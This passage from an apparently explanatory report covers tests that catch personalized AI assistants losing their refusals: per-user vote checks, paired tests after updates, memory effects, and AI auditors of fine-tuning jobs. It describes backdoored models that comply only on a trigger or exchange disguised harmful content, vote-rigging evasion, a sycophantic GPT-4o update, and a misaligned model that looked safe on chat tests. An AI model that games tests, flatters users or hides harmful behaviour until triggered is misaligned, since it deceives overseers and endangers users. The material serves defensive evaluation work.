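This much variation between users is an assumption, but Kireyev's data shows that ignoring repeated users can be misleading. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals appeared to make people significantly more likely to continue. When the analysis accounted for the same people appearing more than once, the margin of error grew more than sixfold and the result was no longer significant. The apparent effect came from persistent users, and 78 percent of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

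Counting justified refusals separately can make the test much sharper. Suppose honest users vote against justified refusals only 30 percent of the time on average, with rates that follow a Beta(3, 7) distribution. About 700 honest users per million would then vote against ten out of ten, far fewer than the 11,200 above, and the test would need only half as many votes. But the service has to check that its users are this tolerant of justified refusals, because voters on LMArena evidently weren't.

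### Tests that voting sites already use

Websites that rank models by votes have their own tests for unusual users. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper about LMArena under its earlier name, each vote gets a p-value, based on the share of earlier votes on the same two models that were at least as favorable to one of them. The test combines the p-values of a user's first j votes into

$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j}\ln p_i$$

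and flags the user if this exceeds a threshold at any of five randomly chosen points, so that nobody can plan around the check. *SciArena* (2025) uses the same test for votes on scientific answers.

The evidence for this method is thin. The researchers tried it on 25 users who typed things like "hi" a hundred times and on 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one normal user. The paper reports a true-positive rate of about 90 percent, but that matches the share of flags that were correct (13 of 14). At that setting, the method detected 52 percent of the abnormal users. It mostly missed people who behaved abnormally only some of the time.

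The test also works poorly for mild refusals. If 65 percent of reference votes go against the refusals, a user who votes against 20 out of 20 gets M = 17.2, well below the threshold of about 60 at that setting. A vote that agrees with the majority can never count as surprising under this method. If only 10 percent of reference votes went against the refusals, the same record would give M = 92 and be flagged, so the test could work for justified refusals.

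*3D Arena* (2025) describes a simpler check that compares each user's votes with the community's in a binomial test and flags probabilities below 0.00001. It flagged 31 of 8,096 users. With a 65 percent baseline, 27 votes out of 27 would fall below that limit. If honest users vary as in the example, about 5,100 in a million would have such a record, so the limit is less strict than it sounds.

Simulating honest users is a better way to set the threshold. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) compares the likelihood of a user's votes with the likelihood of simulated honest votes. It assumes that all honest users share one profile, but a service can draw a separate rate for each simulated user and then draw that user's votes.

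*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) points out that people who know about tests on a user's ratings as a whole can get past them by mixing in ordinary votes. This works against somebody steering a personal model, because each vote for a refusal also trains the model to refuse.

### Files that the count can't judge

Some files contain no refusal pairs. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its voters express. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt that were meant to reflect different values, and none of the 31 features the researchers found is about refusing. The answers in PRISM came from 21 models, which often differed in whether they engaged with the question. If a user's file has no votes against refusals, the user may therefore never have had a chance to cast one.

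If a service shows two independent drafts from one model, refusal pairs, in which exactly one draft refuses, will be rarest for the requests where they would be most informative. When the model refuses a request with probability r, the chance of a refusal pair is 2r(1 − r). That is 50 percent for a doubtful request with r = 0.5, but about 2 percent for an openly harmful one with r = 0.99, so a user could make 50 openly harmful requests and produce only one refusal pair.

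Even a file with many comparisons may have too few refusal pairs to check. With only five such pairs, about one honest user in six would vote against every refusal, if users vary as above. When there are too few pairs, the service should record "not enough data" rather than a pass, which would suggest that it had checked the user's votes on refusals.

Checking only pairs that contain a refusal also misses votes between two compliant answers. On LMArena, answers without sexual content won less often, even after Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal. A user can train a reward model toward harmful content by always choosing the more explicit of two answers.

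Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings each judge a single answer, with no second one for comparison, and some people rate only when they are annoyed. To account for this, a service can take the share of thumbs-down in a user's ratings of refusals, subtract the share in their ratings of other answers, and compare the difference with the reference group's. It should expect a large difference from honest users, since participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* were less satisfied with refusals than with answers containing made-up information.

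The novelist's 12 chapters could affect refusals, but documents have no votes to count, so somebody has to review the topics and instructions across the whole file. AI agents can do part of this work. *Chatbot Arena* describes a usable first step, which is to group prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and have GPT-4 Turbo name each group from ten samples. Its minimum of 32 prompts per group is too high for a file that splits into 240 chunks. With the chunks grouped and named, a reviewer could see how much of the file is about making weapons, for example, and whether an instruction such as "answer without warnings" recurs. That instruction is probably harmless in one style guide, but if it appears at the top of every document, the model could learn to leave out warnings.

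### Probe comparisons

A service can create the missing evidence by inserting probes, which are comparisons whose request and answers it prepared in advance. For example, one answer might refuse an openly harmful request while the other complies but omits any usable detail. Because all users vote on the same probes, topic, length and quality don't vary between users, and the reference rate is easy to measure.

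Movva and colleagues' experiment with prose and lists offers some support. When they learned an annotator's weight from the pairs where the contrast between prose and lists was strongest, a handful of votes improved predictions more than the same number of votes on random pairs. Probes for refusals would presumably be efficient for the same reason, but none of these studies tried them, so their error rates are unknown.

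These probes have drawbacks. The novelist would see a harmful request that she never made, and might pick the compliant answer out of curiosity. A user who is steering might recognize the probe and vote for the refusal. Kireyev, writing about experiments on live users, calls deliberate compliance with risky prompts an ethics burden. A gentler version would wait until the user makes a doubtful request and then show one refusing and one complying draft, though the votes would be less comparable. Either way, the service should keep the probe votes out of the training data, or the check itself could weaken refusals.

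### Privacy

To measure the skew, a service has to record which refusals a person objected to and on what topics. If the person asks about drugs, sex or an illness, that list is sensitive and easier to misuse than the scattered ratings it came from.

Ratings can also reveal things that the user never mentioned. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that preferences for some features differed significantly by politics, age, gender, education and country. For example, people with different political views reacted differently to spiritual reflections and to environmental advice. The researchers compared groups and didn't try to guess any individual's traits, but someone who wanted to could naturally start with a stored set of personal weights. Using a reference group makes it harder to avoid inferring traits. Comparing the novelist with other crime writers is fairer than comparing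 her with everyone, but the service first has to classify her as a crime writer.

Kireyev reports only totals for large groups, with each main result based on at least 500 refused and 1,500 other conversations. A service can treat its reference group the same way. But the check on one user always produces a number about that person. The service can compute that number when an update is due, keep only the total and the number of pairs it is based on, and delete the list of topics. It can also use the number only to decide how thoroughly to test the updated model, which requires no conclusion about the user.

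## Testing the model after each update

A post-update test measures how the adapted model answers, which checks on the data can only predict. For the novelist, the service would run the test each time it trained a new adapter on her feedback and whenever it replaced the underlying shared model.

### The procedure

The test needs two sets of prompts. One contains harmful requests that the model should refuse, such as "How do I open my neighbor's window lock without her noticing?" The other contains harmless requests that resemble them, such as "How do I open my own window now that the key has snapped in the lock?" Without the harmless set, an update that made the model refuse nearly everything would look like an improvement. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for measuring and repairing safety losses after fine-tuning, reports refusals of harmless prompts separately from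 its safety score.

The service sends every prompt to both the original model and the updated one, and keeps everything else the same, including the system prompt, the sampling settings and the server. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. Running the original model twice and comparing the results shows how much of a difference is noise.

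A judge, usually another language model, then labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. Kaplan's judge matched the reviewers' labels on 71 of 72 answers to harmful requests. A judge that mistakes 1 percent of refusals for compliance adds about one percentage point to the compliance rates before and after the update, but almost nothing to the difference between them. That difference becomes unreliable if the update changes how often the judge errs, which a personal adapter could easily do. For example, the novelist's adapter might learn to refuse in the voice of a locksmith who sends the burglar away, and a judge might mistake that refusal for a scene that complies.

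The service can then compare the two models prompt by prompt. Let b be the number of harmful requests that the old model refused and the new one answered, and c the number that the old model answered and the new one refused. With n prompts, the harmful-compliance rate has risen by (b − c)/n. If the update had no effect, each changed prompt would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. McNemar's test (1947) checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists this test for pass-or-fail outcomes.

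Suppose the old model answered 7 of 330 harmful requests and the new one answers 20, including 4 of the original 7. Then the new model answers 16 requests that the old one refused (b = 16) and refuses 3 that the old one answered (c = 3). Nineteen fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly only 0.4 percent of the time, so the update has almost certainly weakened refusals. A person can also read the 19 changed pairs in a few minutes to check whether the judge got them right.

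*RADE* (2026) proposes tracking the share of prompts whose outcome changed, which is (b + c)/n, or 5.8 percent here. This share can show changes that cancel out in the harmful-compliance rate. For example, if ten requests about drugs went from refused to answered and ten about fraud went from answered to refused, the rate would stay the same. Neither number changes when the model still complies but gives a more harmful answer, so the judge should also grade severity.

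### Testing a personal reward model directly

The service can test a personal reward model without generating any new text. The reward model scores a prepared refusal and a prepared harmful answer to each of a set of harmful requests, and the service calculates the share of pairs in which the refusal scores higher. RewardBench, on which Dong and colleagues saw safety scores fall after personalization, also uses such comparisons. The service should add harmless requests for which the full answer should score higher, because otherwise a reward model that always favored refusals would score 100 percent.

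A reward model can change substantially without changing any rankings. If the average lead of refusals over harmful answers fell from 5 to 1, the share of pairs in which the refusal scores higher could stay at 100 percent, while the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the refusal at the average lead would fall from 99 to 73 percent. This doesn't affect a service that only selects among finished drafts, because selection depends only on their order. If the service trains its language model on the rewards, the size of the lead matters too. The service should therefore record the average lead along with the share.

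A good score on pairs doesn't guarantee good answers either. Suppose the language model writes 16 drafts in reply to a harmful request and four of them comply. If each of the four has an independent 5 percent chance of scoring above the best refusal, the user receives a harmful answer about 19 percent of the time. Testing the reward model directly on pairs therefore can't replace testing it together with the language model, but it helps to find the cause when the combined test fails.

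### What 330 prompts can show

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test may still give them occasionally. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in 330 independent prompts is (1 − p)³³⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent at p = 0.9 percent, so a clean result is still compatible with about one harmful answer in 110 requests. The uncertainty is much larger for a single category. If 30 of the prompts are about weapons and the model refuses them all, its true rate of harmful answers to such requests could be as high as 9.5 percent, using the same 5 percent threshold.

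Detecting a rise takes more prompts the smaller the rise is. If the service gives each model its own random set of n prompts, and the true rates are p₁ before the update and p₂ after it, it needs roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The constant 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, counting apparent changes in both directions, and 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the rise, at 80 percent. The formula gives about 3,800 prompts per model for a rise from 2 to 3 percent and about 375 for a rise from 2 to 6 percent. For the larger rise, 330 prompts are slightly too few and give a power of about 75 percent. A service that looks only for increases can replace 1.96 with 1.645, which raises the power with 330 prompts to about 84 percent.

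Many published tests are much smaller than this. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests, which he calculated were enough to reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. He also calculated that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 percent from 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

The prompts need to be independent. A service could get 330 prompts by writing 55 requests in six wordings each, but a model that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, accounting for these groups tripled the standard error. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. When the variance triples, 330 prompts give only as much precision as 110 independent ones.

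### What pairing gains

Sending the same prompts to the old and new models removes chance differences caused by giving them different prompts. How much this helps depends on the overlap between the requests each model answers. The table shows roughly how many prompts the test needs for 80 percent power, depending on how many of the old model's harmful answers the new model repeats.

| Rise in harmful compliance | Separate prompts for each model | Same prompts, half of the old harmful answers repeated | Same prompts, all of them repeated |
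|---|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 6% | 375 | 290 | 200 |
| From 2% to 3% | 3,800 | 2,350 | 800 |

Pairing helps most when the new model answers every harmful request that the old one did, plus a few more. It helps least when the answers are random, because a model that complies with a request one time in ten will often refuse it before the update and answer it afterward, or the reverse, even if the update didn't change its behavior.

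The remedy is to collect several answers to each prompt. Miller gives the sample size for a paired test as

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\;\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the difference to detect, and the two z values are the same constants as before. ω² is the variance across prompts in the real difference between the models. The σ² terms measure the randomness in each model's answers, and K is the number of answers per prompt. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

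All users of a personalization service start from the same shared model, so the service can collect 50 answers per prompt from that model once and reuse them for every user whose test needs no personal context. This almost removes one of the two σ² terms without extra sampling for each user.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance there is in the model's choice of words. Lowering it changes the model's behavior, so the service would be testing a model that the novelist never uses. In Kaplan's comparisons, the judge accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability, so adding prompts would help more than improving the judge.

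### A rule for blocking

The obvious rule, blocking an update when the test finds a statistically significant rise, lets more updates through when the test is poor. With 20 prompts, almost no update would fail.

The service can release an update only if the test rules out a rise in the rate of harmful answers larger than some tolerance. Suppose the true rate stays at 2 percent after an update, and the service tests each model on a separate set of 330 prompts. The 90 percent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 1.8 points on each side, so the test could not rule out a rise of one point. To do so with 80 percent power, the service would need about 2,400 prompts per model. It would need about 1,240 if it gave both models the same prompts and the new model answered harmfully on half of the prompts where the old one did.

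That is a lot of testing for one person's adapter. A compromise is to block an update that shows a clear rise, release one whose interval lies below the tolerance, and run more prompts when the result falls in between. The service should set whichever rule it chooses before looking at the results. It should also limit refusals of harmless requests, since the novelist could fairly complain if her assistant stopped describing burglaries altogether.

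### How much scores vary between training runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a safety score depends on details that should not matter. They tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, and the Llama model also on its own answers to the same questions. They repeated each of the six setups with five random seeds, which set the order of the data and other chance elements of training, and saved the model after each of five passes over the data. They then sent each of the resulting 150 checkpoints 440 harmful requests in 44 categories.

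Tuning on the human-written answers raised harmful compliance in every case, but by varying amounts. The most extreme case was the Llama model after four passes over Dolly, with a rate of 73 or 82 percent depending on the seed. Further passes either raised the rate or left it unchanged. The Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped enough that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

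These rates are far higher than a service would accept in an adapter it released, and a spread of nine points isn't possible around a rate of 2 percent. The training sets were also nearly 60 times as large as the novelist's file. Kaplan's repeated runs with new seeds agreed within their margins of error, so the variation is not always this large. Still, one training recipe can produce adapters with different levels of safety, so the service has to test each adapter it will serve instead of approving the recipe once.

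A fixed pass mark can also give the wrong result for adapters whose true rate is close to it. Suppose the mark is 5 percent and the service uses 330 prompts. An adapter with a true rate of 4 percent will fail about 18 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 6 percent will pass about 23 percent of the time. Retries make a wrong pass more likely. If the service retrains with a new seed after each failure and accepts the first pass, a recipe that always produces a true rate of 6 percent has a 54 percent chance of passing within three attempts. A service that allows retries should test the final adapter again on new prompts.

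Fraser and colleagues found that training the Llama model on its own answers increased its compliance with harmful requests far less than training it on human-written answers. The novelist's 200 comparisons may therefore be less risky than her chapters, because the shared model wrote both answers in each comparison. But the researchers trained the model on every answer it gave, not on answers that one person had selected.

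They also tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which runs a check before making the tuned model available. On average, the tuned models complied with harmful requests less often than the original. But when they complied with requests for hateful text, some answers were more toxic than any from the original, including a death threat about voting. A count of refusals would have shown only the improvement. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten test prompts about campaigning, and they had to drop those prompts. A company that tests an adapted model through a provider's interface should arrange the tests with the provider first.

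The test should also cover settings that users can change. Kaplan tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before answering, on correct medical advice. After tuning, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 9 percentage points with reasoning on, which was within the noise, and by 31 points with reasoning off. This comparison was unplanned and used only 35 requests, but a larger, planned experiment with harmful advice showed the same pattern. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the tuned model gave harmful answers to 2 percent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 percent with it off. If the novelist's assistant has a "quick answer" button, the service should also run the test in that mode.

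Tuned reasoning models were also much more likely than the original to run out of space before answering. Kaplan at first discarded these attempts and prompted the model again, but later found signs that this had hidden some of the change from tuning. A test should count unanswered prompts separately rather than drop them.

### Which version to compare with

Suppose the novelist's assistant starts with a harmful-compliance rate of 2 percent, and each monthly update adds one percentage point. If the service allows a rise of one point and compares each version only with the last, all twelve updates pass, even if the test measures the rate perfectly. After a year the rate is 14 percent.

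Comparing every version with the original shared model makes a gradual rise easier to detect. If the rate starts at 2 percent and rises by one point with each update, a test with separate sets of 330 prompts has only about a 13 percent chance of detecting the first increase. By the fifth update, the rate is 7 percent, and the test has an 88 percent chance of detecting the rise. Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful because it shows which update to undo.

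The example of twelve updates is a calculation, and nobody seems to have tracked one person's adapter through a year of updates that each passed the test. Real drift may be less regular. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked safety during single fine-tuning runs on harmless data. In Qwen3-8B and Llama 2, safety declined gradually and then collapsed, while in Llama 3.1 the decline was more even on one of the two datasets. If a series of updates behaves like one long run, several small declines in safety could come before a large one, which is another reason to monitor the total change.

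A service can measure the full change a user experiences only by comparing the updated model with the model without any adapter. Kaplan mostly compared models tuned on harmful advice with models tuned on correct advice, because he wanted to isolate the effect of the harmful content. If a service likewise compared the novelist's adapter with one trained on a harmless reference file, it would miss any damage that ordinary training does, such as the 31-point drop after training on correct advice.

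A baseline also goes out of date when the service replaces the shared model. The service then has to test the new model and retrain the novelist's adapter. An absolute limit on the harmful-compliance rate guards against a slow rise across several generations of shared models, each slightly worse than the one before.

*RADE* recommends testing every update on a permanent set of prompts and on a fresh one. The permanent set makes results comparable over time. The fresh set matters because a service that sees its scores each month will tend to fix the specific failures they reveal, for example by adding refusals of similar prompts to the training data. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which extra safety training on chat prompts made a misaligned model look good on chat tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

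Testing after every update also makes a false alarm more likely. A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless updates has a 46 percent chance of flagging at least one of twelve, if the errors are independent. Testing ten categories separately raises that chance further. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each comparison, which can change conclusions considerably. In a public ranking, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models lost their statistical significance after such a correction.

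### Testing with the user's memory loaded

Stored memories can weaken refusals too, by supplying an innocent reason for a harmful request. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (January 2026) measured this effect with PS-Bench, a benchmark of 750 harmful requests in eight categories. The researchers sent the requests to five models, first without any user information and then with three memories that a memory system had retrieved from harmless past conversations. They repeated this for ten invented users and five memory systems. The table shows how often, on average, the models complied with the harmful requests.

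| Model | Without memory | With memory, lowest to highest of five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Compliance with harmful requests rose in all 25 combinations, by 16 to 244 percent of its starting value. It generally rose less with a system that stores abstract summaries than with those that keep detailed episodes. Memories had the largest effect when their subject matched the request. For instance, adding conversations about money troubles raised compliance mainly for requests about financial crime. The researchers also wrote 1,986 harmful requests that fitted individual users' lives. Without memory, Qwen3-235B answered these about as often as the general ones, but with memory it answered them far more often.

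Some of the requests are mild, such as "Should I sell sex?", so not every compliant answer would do harm. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3 percent of 160 answers. The users and their conversations were partly synthetic, and each request was tested on its own, though a real user might approach a subject over several messages. These limitations don't explain the rise, because the judge and the requests were the same with and without memory.

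The test therefore has to run with the novelist's own memory loaded. It should also include harmful requests close to her usual subjects, such as requests for help with real break-ins or poisons.

The experiment tested memory without any personal training. A service that uses both should test the shared model and the adapted model, each with and without memory, because the effects may not simply add up. Suppose the shared model's rate is 2 percent, memory alone raises it to 5 percent, and the adapter alone raises it to 4 percent. Adding the two increases predicts 7 percent for the combination, but the true rate could be 12 percent if the adapter makes the model more likely to accept the innocent reason that memory provides. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly warns that merging adapters may invalidate the safety assumptions under which each was tested.

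The four runs also show what to repair. If memory causes most of the rise, retraining the adapter won't help. The researchers tried picking out memories that might make a harmful request seem legitimate and adding a reminder not to use them that way. With GPT-4o-mini and a system called MemOS, this lowered the rate from 28.7 to 19.6 percent, below the 23.1 percent without memory. With another system, A-Mem, the rate fell less, and the assistant became noticeably worse at using what it knew about the user.

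### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had done well in the company's own tests. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The main source for this account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

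The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

Suppose, for example, that the reward for a frank answer exceeds the reward for a flattering one by 1.0, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 toward flattery. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.6, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, and training starts to favor flattery.

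Before release, OpenAI evaluated the model with all the changes combined. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But none of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, but some reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company weighed these reports against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

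The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems of personality, reliability, deception or hallucination, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to consider an opt-in trial phase. The post appeared four days after the rollback began, so it describes planned changes and does not show whether they worked.

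This was one model for all users, and the same failure is harder to catch in a personal adapter. The ratings come from one person, so no one else's can offset them. A trial with users reveals little, because the only user is the person whose taste shaped the adapter, and someone who is steering the model will be pleased with the result. Expert testers can't try every adapter, but they could try a random sample and the adapters whose answers changed most.

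A crowd of users won't quickly notice a problem in a model personalized for one person. If a novelist's assistant begins to agree with everything she writes, or to answer requests it used to refuse, she may see no reason to report it. The service therefore needs to test for more than harmful compliance, including whether the assistant still points out a flaw in her plot when she asks for an honest opinion.

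## Comparing data review, model tests and both together

A fixed test uses the same questions for every adapter, whatever the user's file contained. A reviewer who reads only the file can guess what it might teach the model but can't see whether the model learned it. Egler and colleagues compared these two approaches and their combination on the same cases. They had an AI agent audit fine-tuning jobs, varied the tools it could use, and measured how well it told harmful jobs from harmless ones. Most of their harmful datasets drew no flags from OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

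### The cases and the auditor

The cases are 13 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that the researchers tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight are harmful, including some that stop refusing only when given a certain instruction or trigger and some that exchange harmful content in disguised form. Other harmful models learned from insecure code, from a file with 1 percent harmful items, or from a misaligned teacher by subliminal learning. The researchers first confirmed that each harmful model misbehaved when prompted in the right way. The five harmless models learned from Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

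The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, which had instructions but no special training for the task. Depending on the setup, it could

- read single items of the training file,
- get a summary of the whole file,
- put questions to the tuned model and the original side by side,
- run a fixed test of 330 harmful requests (HEx-PHI),
- run the same test in a form adapted to the training data, or
- write and run Python code.

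It used these tools in any order and ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. The instructions reserved 9 and 10 for severe and systematic safety failures. For each set of tools, it audited each model 20 times, which makes 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

### What each set of tools detected

Egler and colleagues report an AUROC for each set of tools, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

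$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{harmful}} = s_{\text{harmless}})$$

A perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is backwards more often than not.

Suppose three harmful jobs score 9, 9 and 4, and three harmless ones score 9, 5 and 2. In the nine possible pairs, the harmful job scores higher five times, ties twice and scores lower twice. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. But a service that tolerates no false alarms would need a threshold above 9, which would catch none of the harmful jobs. The detection rate at a low false-positive rate is usually more informative, because the AUROC also includes lenient thresholds that no service would use.

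| Tools | AUROC | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 0.563 | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Fixed test | 0.761 | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Data | 0.849 | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questioning | 0.788 | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questioning, fixed test | 0.849 | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questioning, summary | 0.833 | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
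| Data, questioning, adapted test | 0.865 | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questioning, adapted test, summary | 0.811 | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same with Python | 0.811 | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The full set of tools has the best detection rate at 1 percent false positives, 56.2 percent, but this result is fragile. The percentages work out to 90 harmful audits and one harmless audit with scores of 9 or more. Raising the threshold to 10 removes the false alarm but leaves only 10 detections.

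This probably explains the odd result in the row above. Without Python, detection was only 4.2 percent at 1 percent false positives, yet the two setups are almost equal at 5 percent. The auditor used Python mainly to encode and decode text, which matters for only some of the cases. A couple more harmless audits scoring 9 would be enough to produce the gap, because they would rule out 9 as a threshold.

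One false alarm in 100 independent audits is compatible with a true rate from 0.03 to 5.4 percent. These audits weren't independent, since they covered only five harmless models. The results in the 5 percent column are a little steadier. In that column, every setup that combined the data with a test detected between 57 and 61 percent.

### Why the data and the tests help each other

Free questioning was close to guessing because the auditor didn't know what to ask. Several of the harmful models refuse ordinary harmful requests and comply only with requests that resemble their training data. In one audit, the tuned model answered 0.67 percent of the harmful requests under normal conditions and 31.33 percent when the test imitated the training file. In another, the rates were 10 and 84 percent. A service running only the fixed test might well have released the first of these models.

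By reading the file, the auditor learns which conditions to test. The test then shows whether the auditor's suspicion was right, which matters as much for harmless files as for harmful ones. An odd instruction that recurs throughout a file may teach the model nothing dangerous, and an auditor who can't test the model has to guess whether to give a high or low score. With the data alone, the auditor detected 18.1 percent of harmful cases without a false alarm. Adding questioning and the adapted test raised that to 45.3 percent, while adding questioning and the fixed test lowered it to 1.9 percent.

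Adding questioning to the data review, without a test, made the ranking worse (0.788 against 0.849). A likely reason is that a few hand-picked questions don't show how often a model gives bad answers. An auditor that gets one bad answer from a harmless model can't tell whether the original model would also have given it one time in a hundred. Running 330 requests on both models produces a rate for each, which the auditor can compare.

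In the novelist's file, an auditor would notice that her votes against refusals mostly concern break-ins in fiction. It could then rewrite the harmful requests about burglary as requests for crime stories, send them to both the shared model and her adapter, and compare how often each gives instructions that would work on a real house. If the adapter only writes livelier scenes, the suspicion that her votes made it more likely to give such instructions was wrong. The auditor would write a different test for a user whose skewed votes were about chemistry homework.

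### Finding rare items in a large file

The auditor saw one item at a time, and its audits lasted around 20 turns, some of which it used for questions and tests. Suppose it reads 20 random items from a file of 1,000 that contains 10 harmful ones. It has about an 82 percent chance of seeing none of the harmful items. It would have to read about 260 items to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

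The summary tool covers every item. It splits the file into chunks of 100 items and gives each chunk to a smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, which copies out any item that looks like an attempt to weaken safety training. Another instance of Haiku then condenses the findings into an overview. The auditor receives the overview and the copied items, which it can use to question the tuned model. With this tool, the auditor could find the file with 1 percent harmful items, which it mostly missed otherwise.

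Because Haiku looks for suspicious items, this kind of summary can miss a pattern of items that each look harmless, as item-level screening can. None of the novelist's 22 votes against refusals would look like an attack, and if they were spread over three chunks, Haiku would process only seven or eight at a time. For personalization data, the instructions should also tell Haiku to report tendencies, such as which way the user votes on refusals and on what subjects. The service can count the votes exactly beforehand and give the auditor the totals.

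### Harmless models with high scores

Giving the auditor more tools made its scores for harmful models higher and more consistent, but it also raised the scores of some harmless models. As a result, the AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.811 when the auditor had both the adapted test and the summary.

Some of those high scores were justified. The model tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. The auditor also got the Alpaca model to answer a harmful request that the original refused, which fits the earlier finding that tuning on Alpaca weakens refusals. Teaching material on insecure code can be a source of exploits. Other high scores look like mistakes. The auditor rated the protein model as risky because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

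Egler and colleagues add that a strong enough auditor can get a harmful answer from almost any model, including one that nobody has tampered with. Comparing the original and tuned models under the same conditions helps, because a trick that works on both is not evidence that the tuning caused the harmful answer.

The labels in this study reflect what the researchers intended to build. A service that wants to protect refusals needs to know how training changed the model's behavior, and by that standard the Alpaca model may count as harmful. The novelist's adapter could be a similar case, made in good faith but leaving the model less safe than it was before training. A study of personalization would have to label each adapter by a large test of its behavior, and the false-positive rate could then be lower or higher than the published one.

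### Pooling ten audits

Audits of the same model often disagreed, partly because an auditor can focus too much on a few examples. Egler and colleagues therefore had ten auditors independently examine each model and gave their reports to a further auditor, which could read the full transcripts, do its own investigation and set the final score. All of the auditors were limited to examining the data and questioning the model.

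| Data and questioning | AUROC | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single audit | 0.788 | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Ten audits and a final auditor | 0.843 | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Most of the gain from pooling is at the strictest thresholds, where a single stray score matters most. Suppose one audit in 20 wrongly gives a harmless model a 9. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than half of ten audits make that mistake is about three in a million. Pooling can't remove an error that all the auditors share, such as the belief that the protein data was false. Even if the final auditor raised no false alarms in 100 audits of harmless models, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Nobody has reported what pooling adds to the adapted test, which reached 45.3 percent without it.

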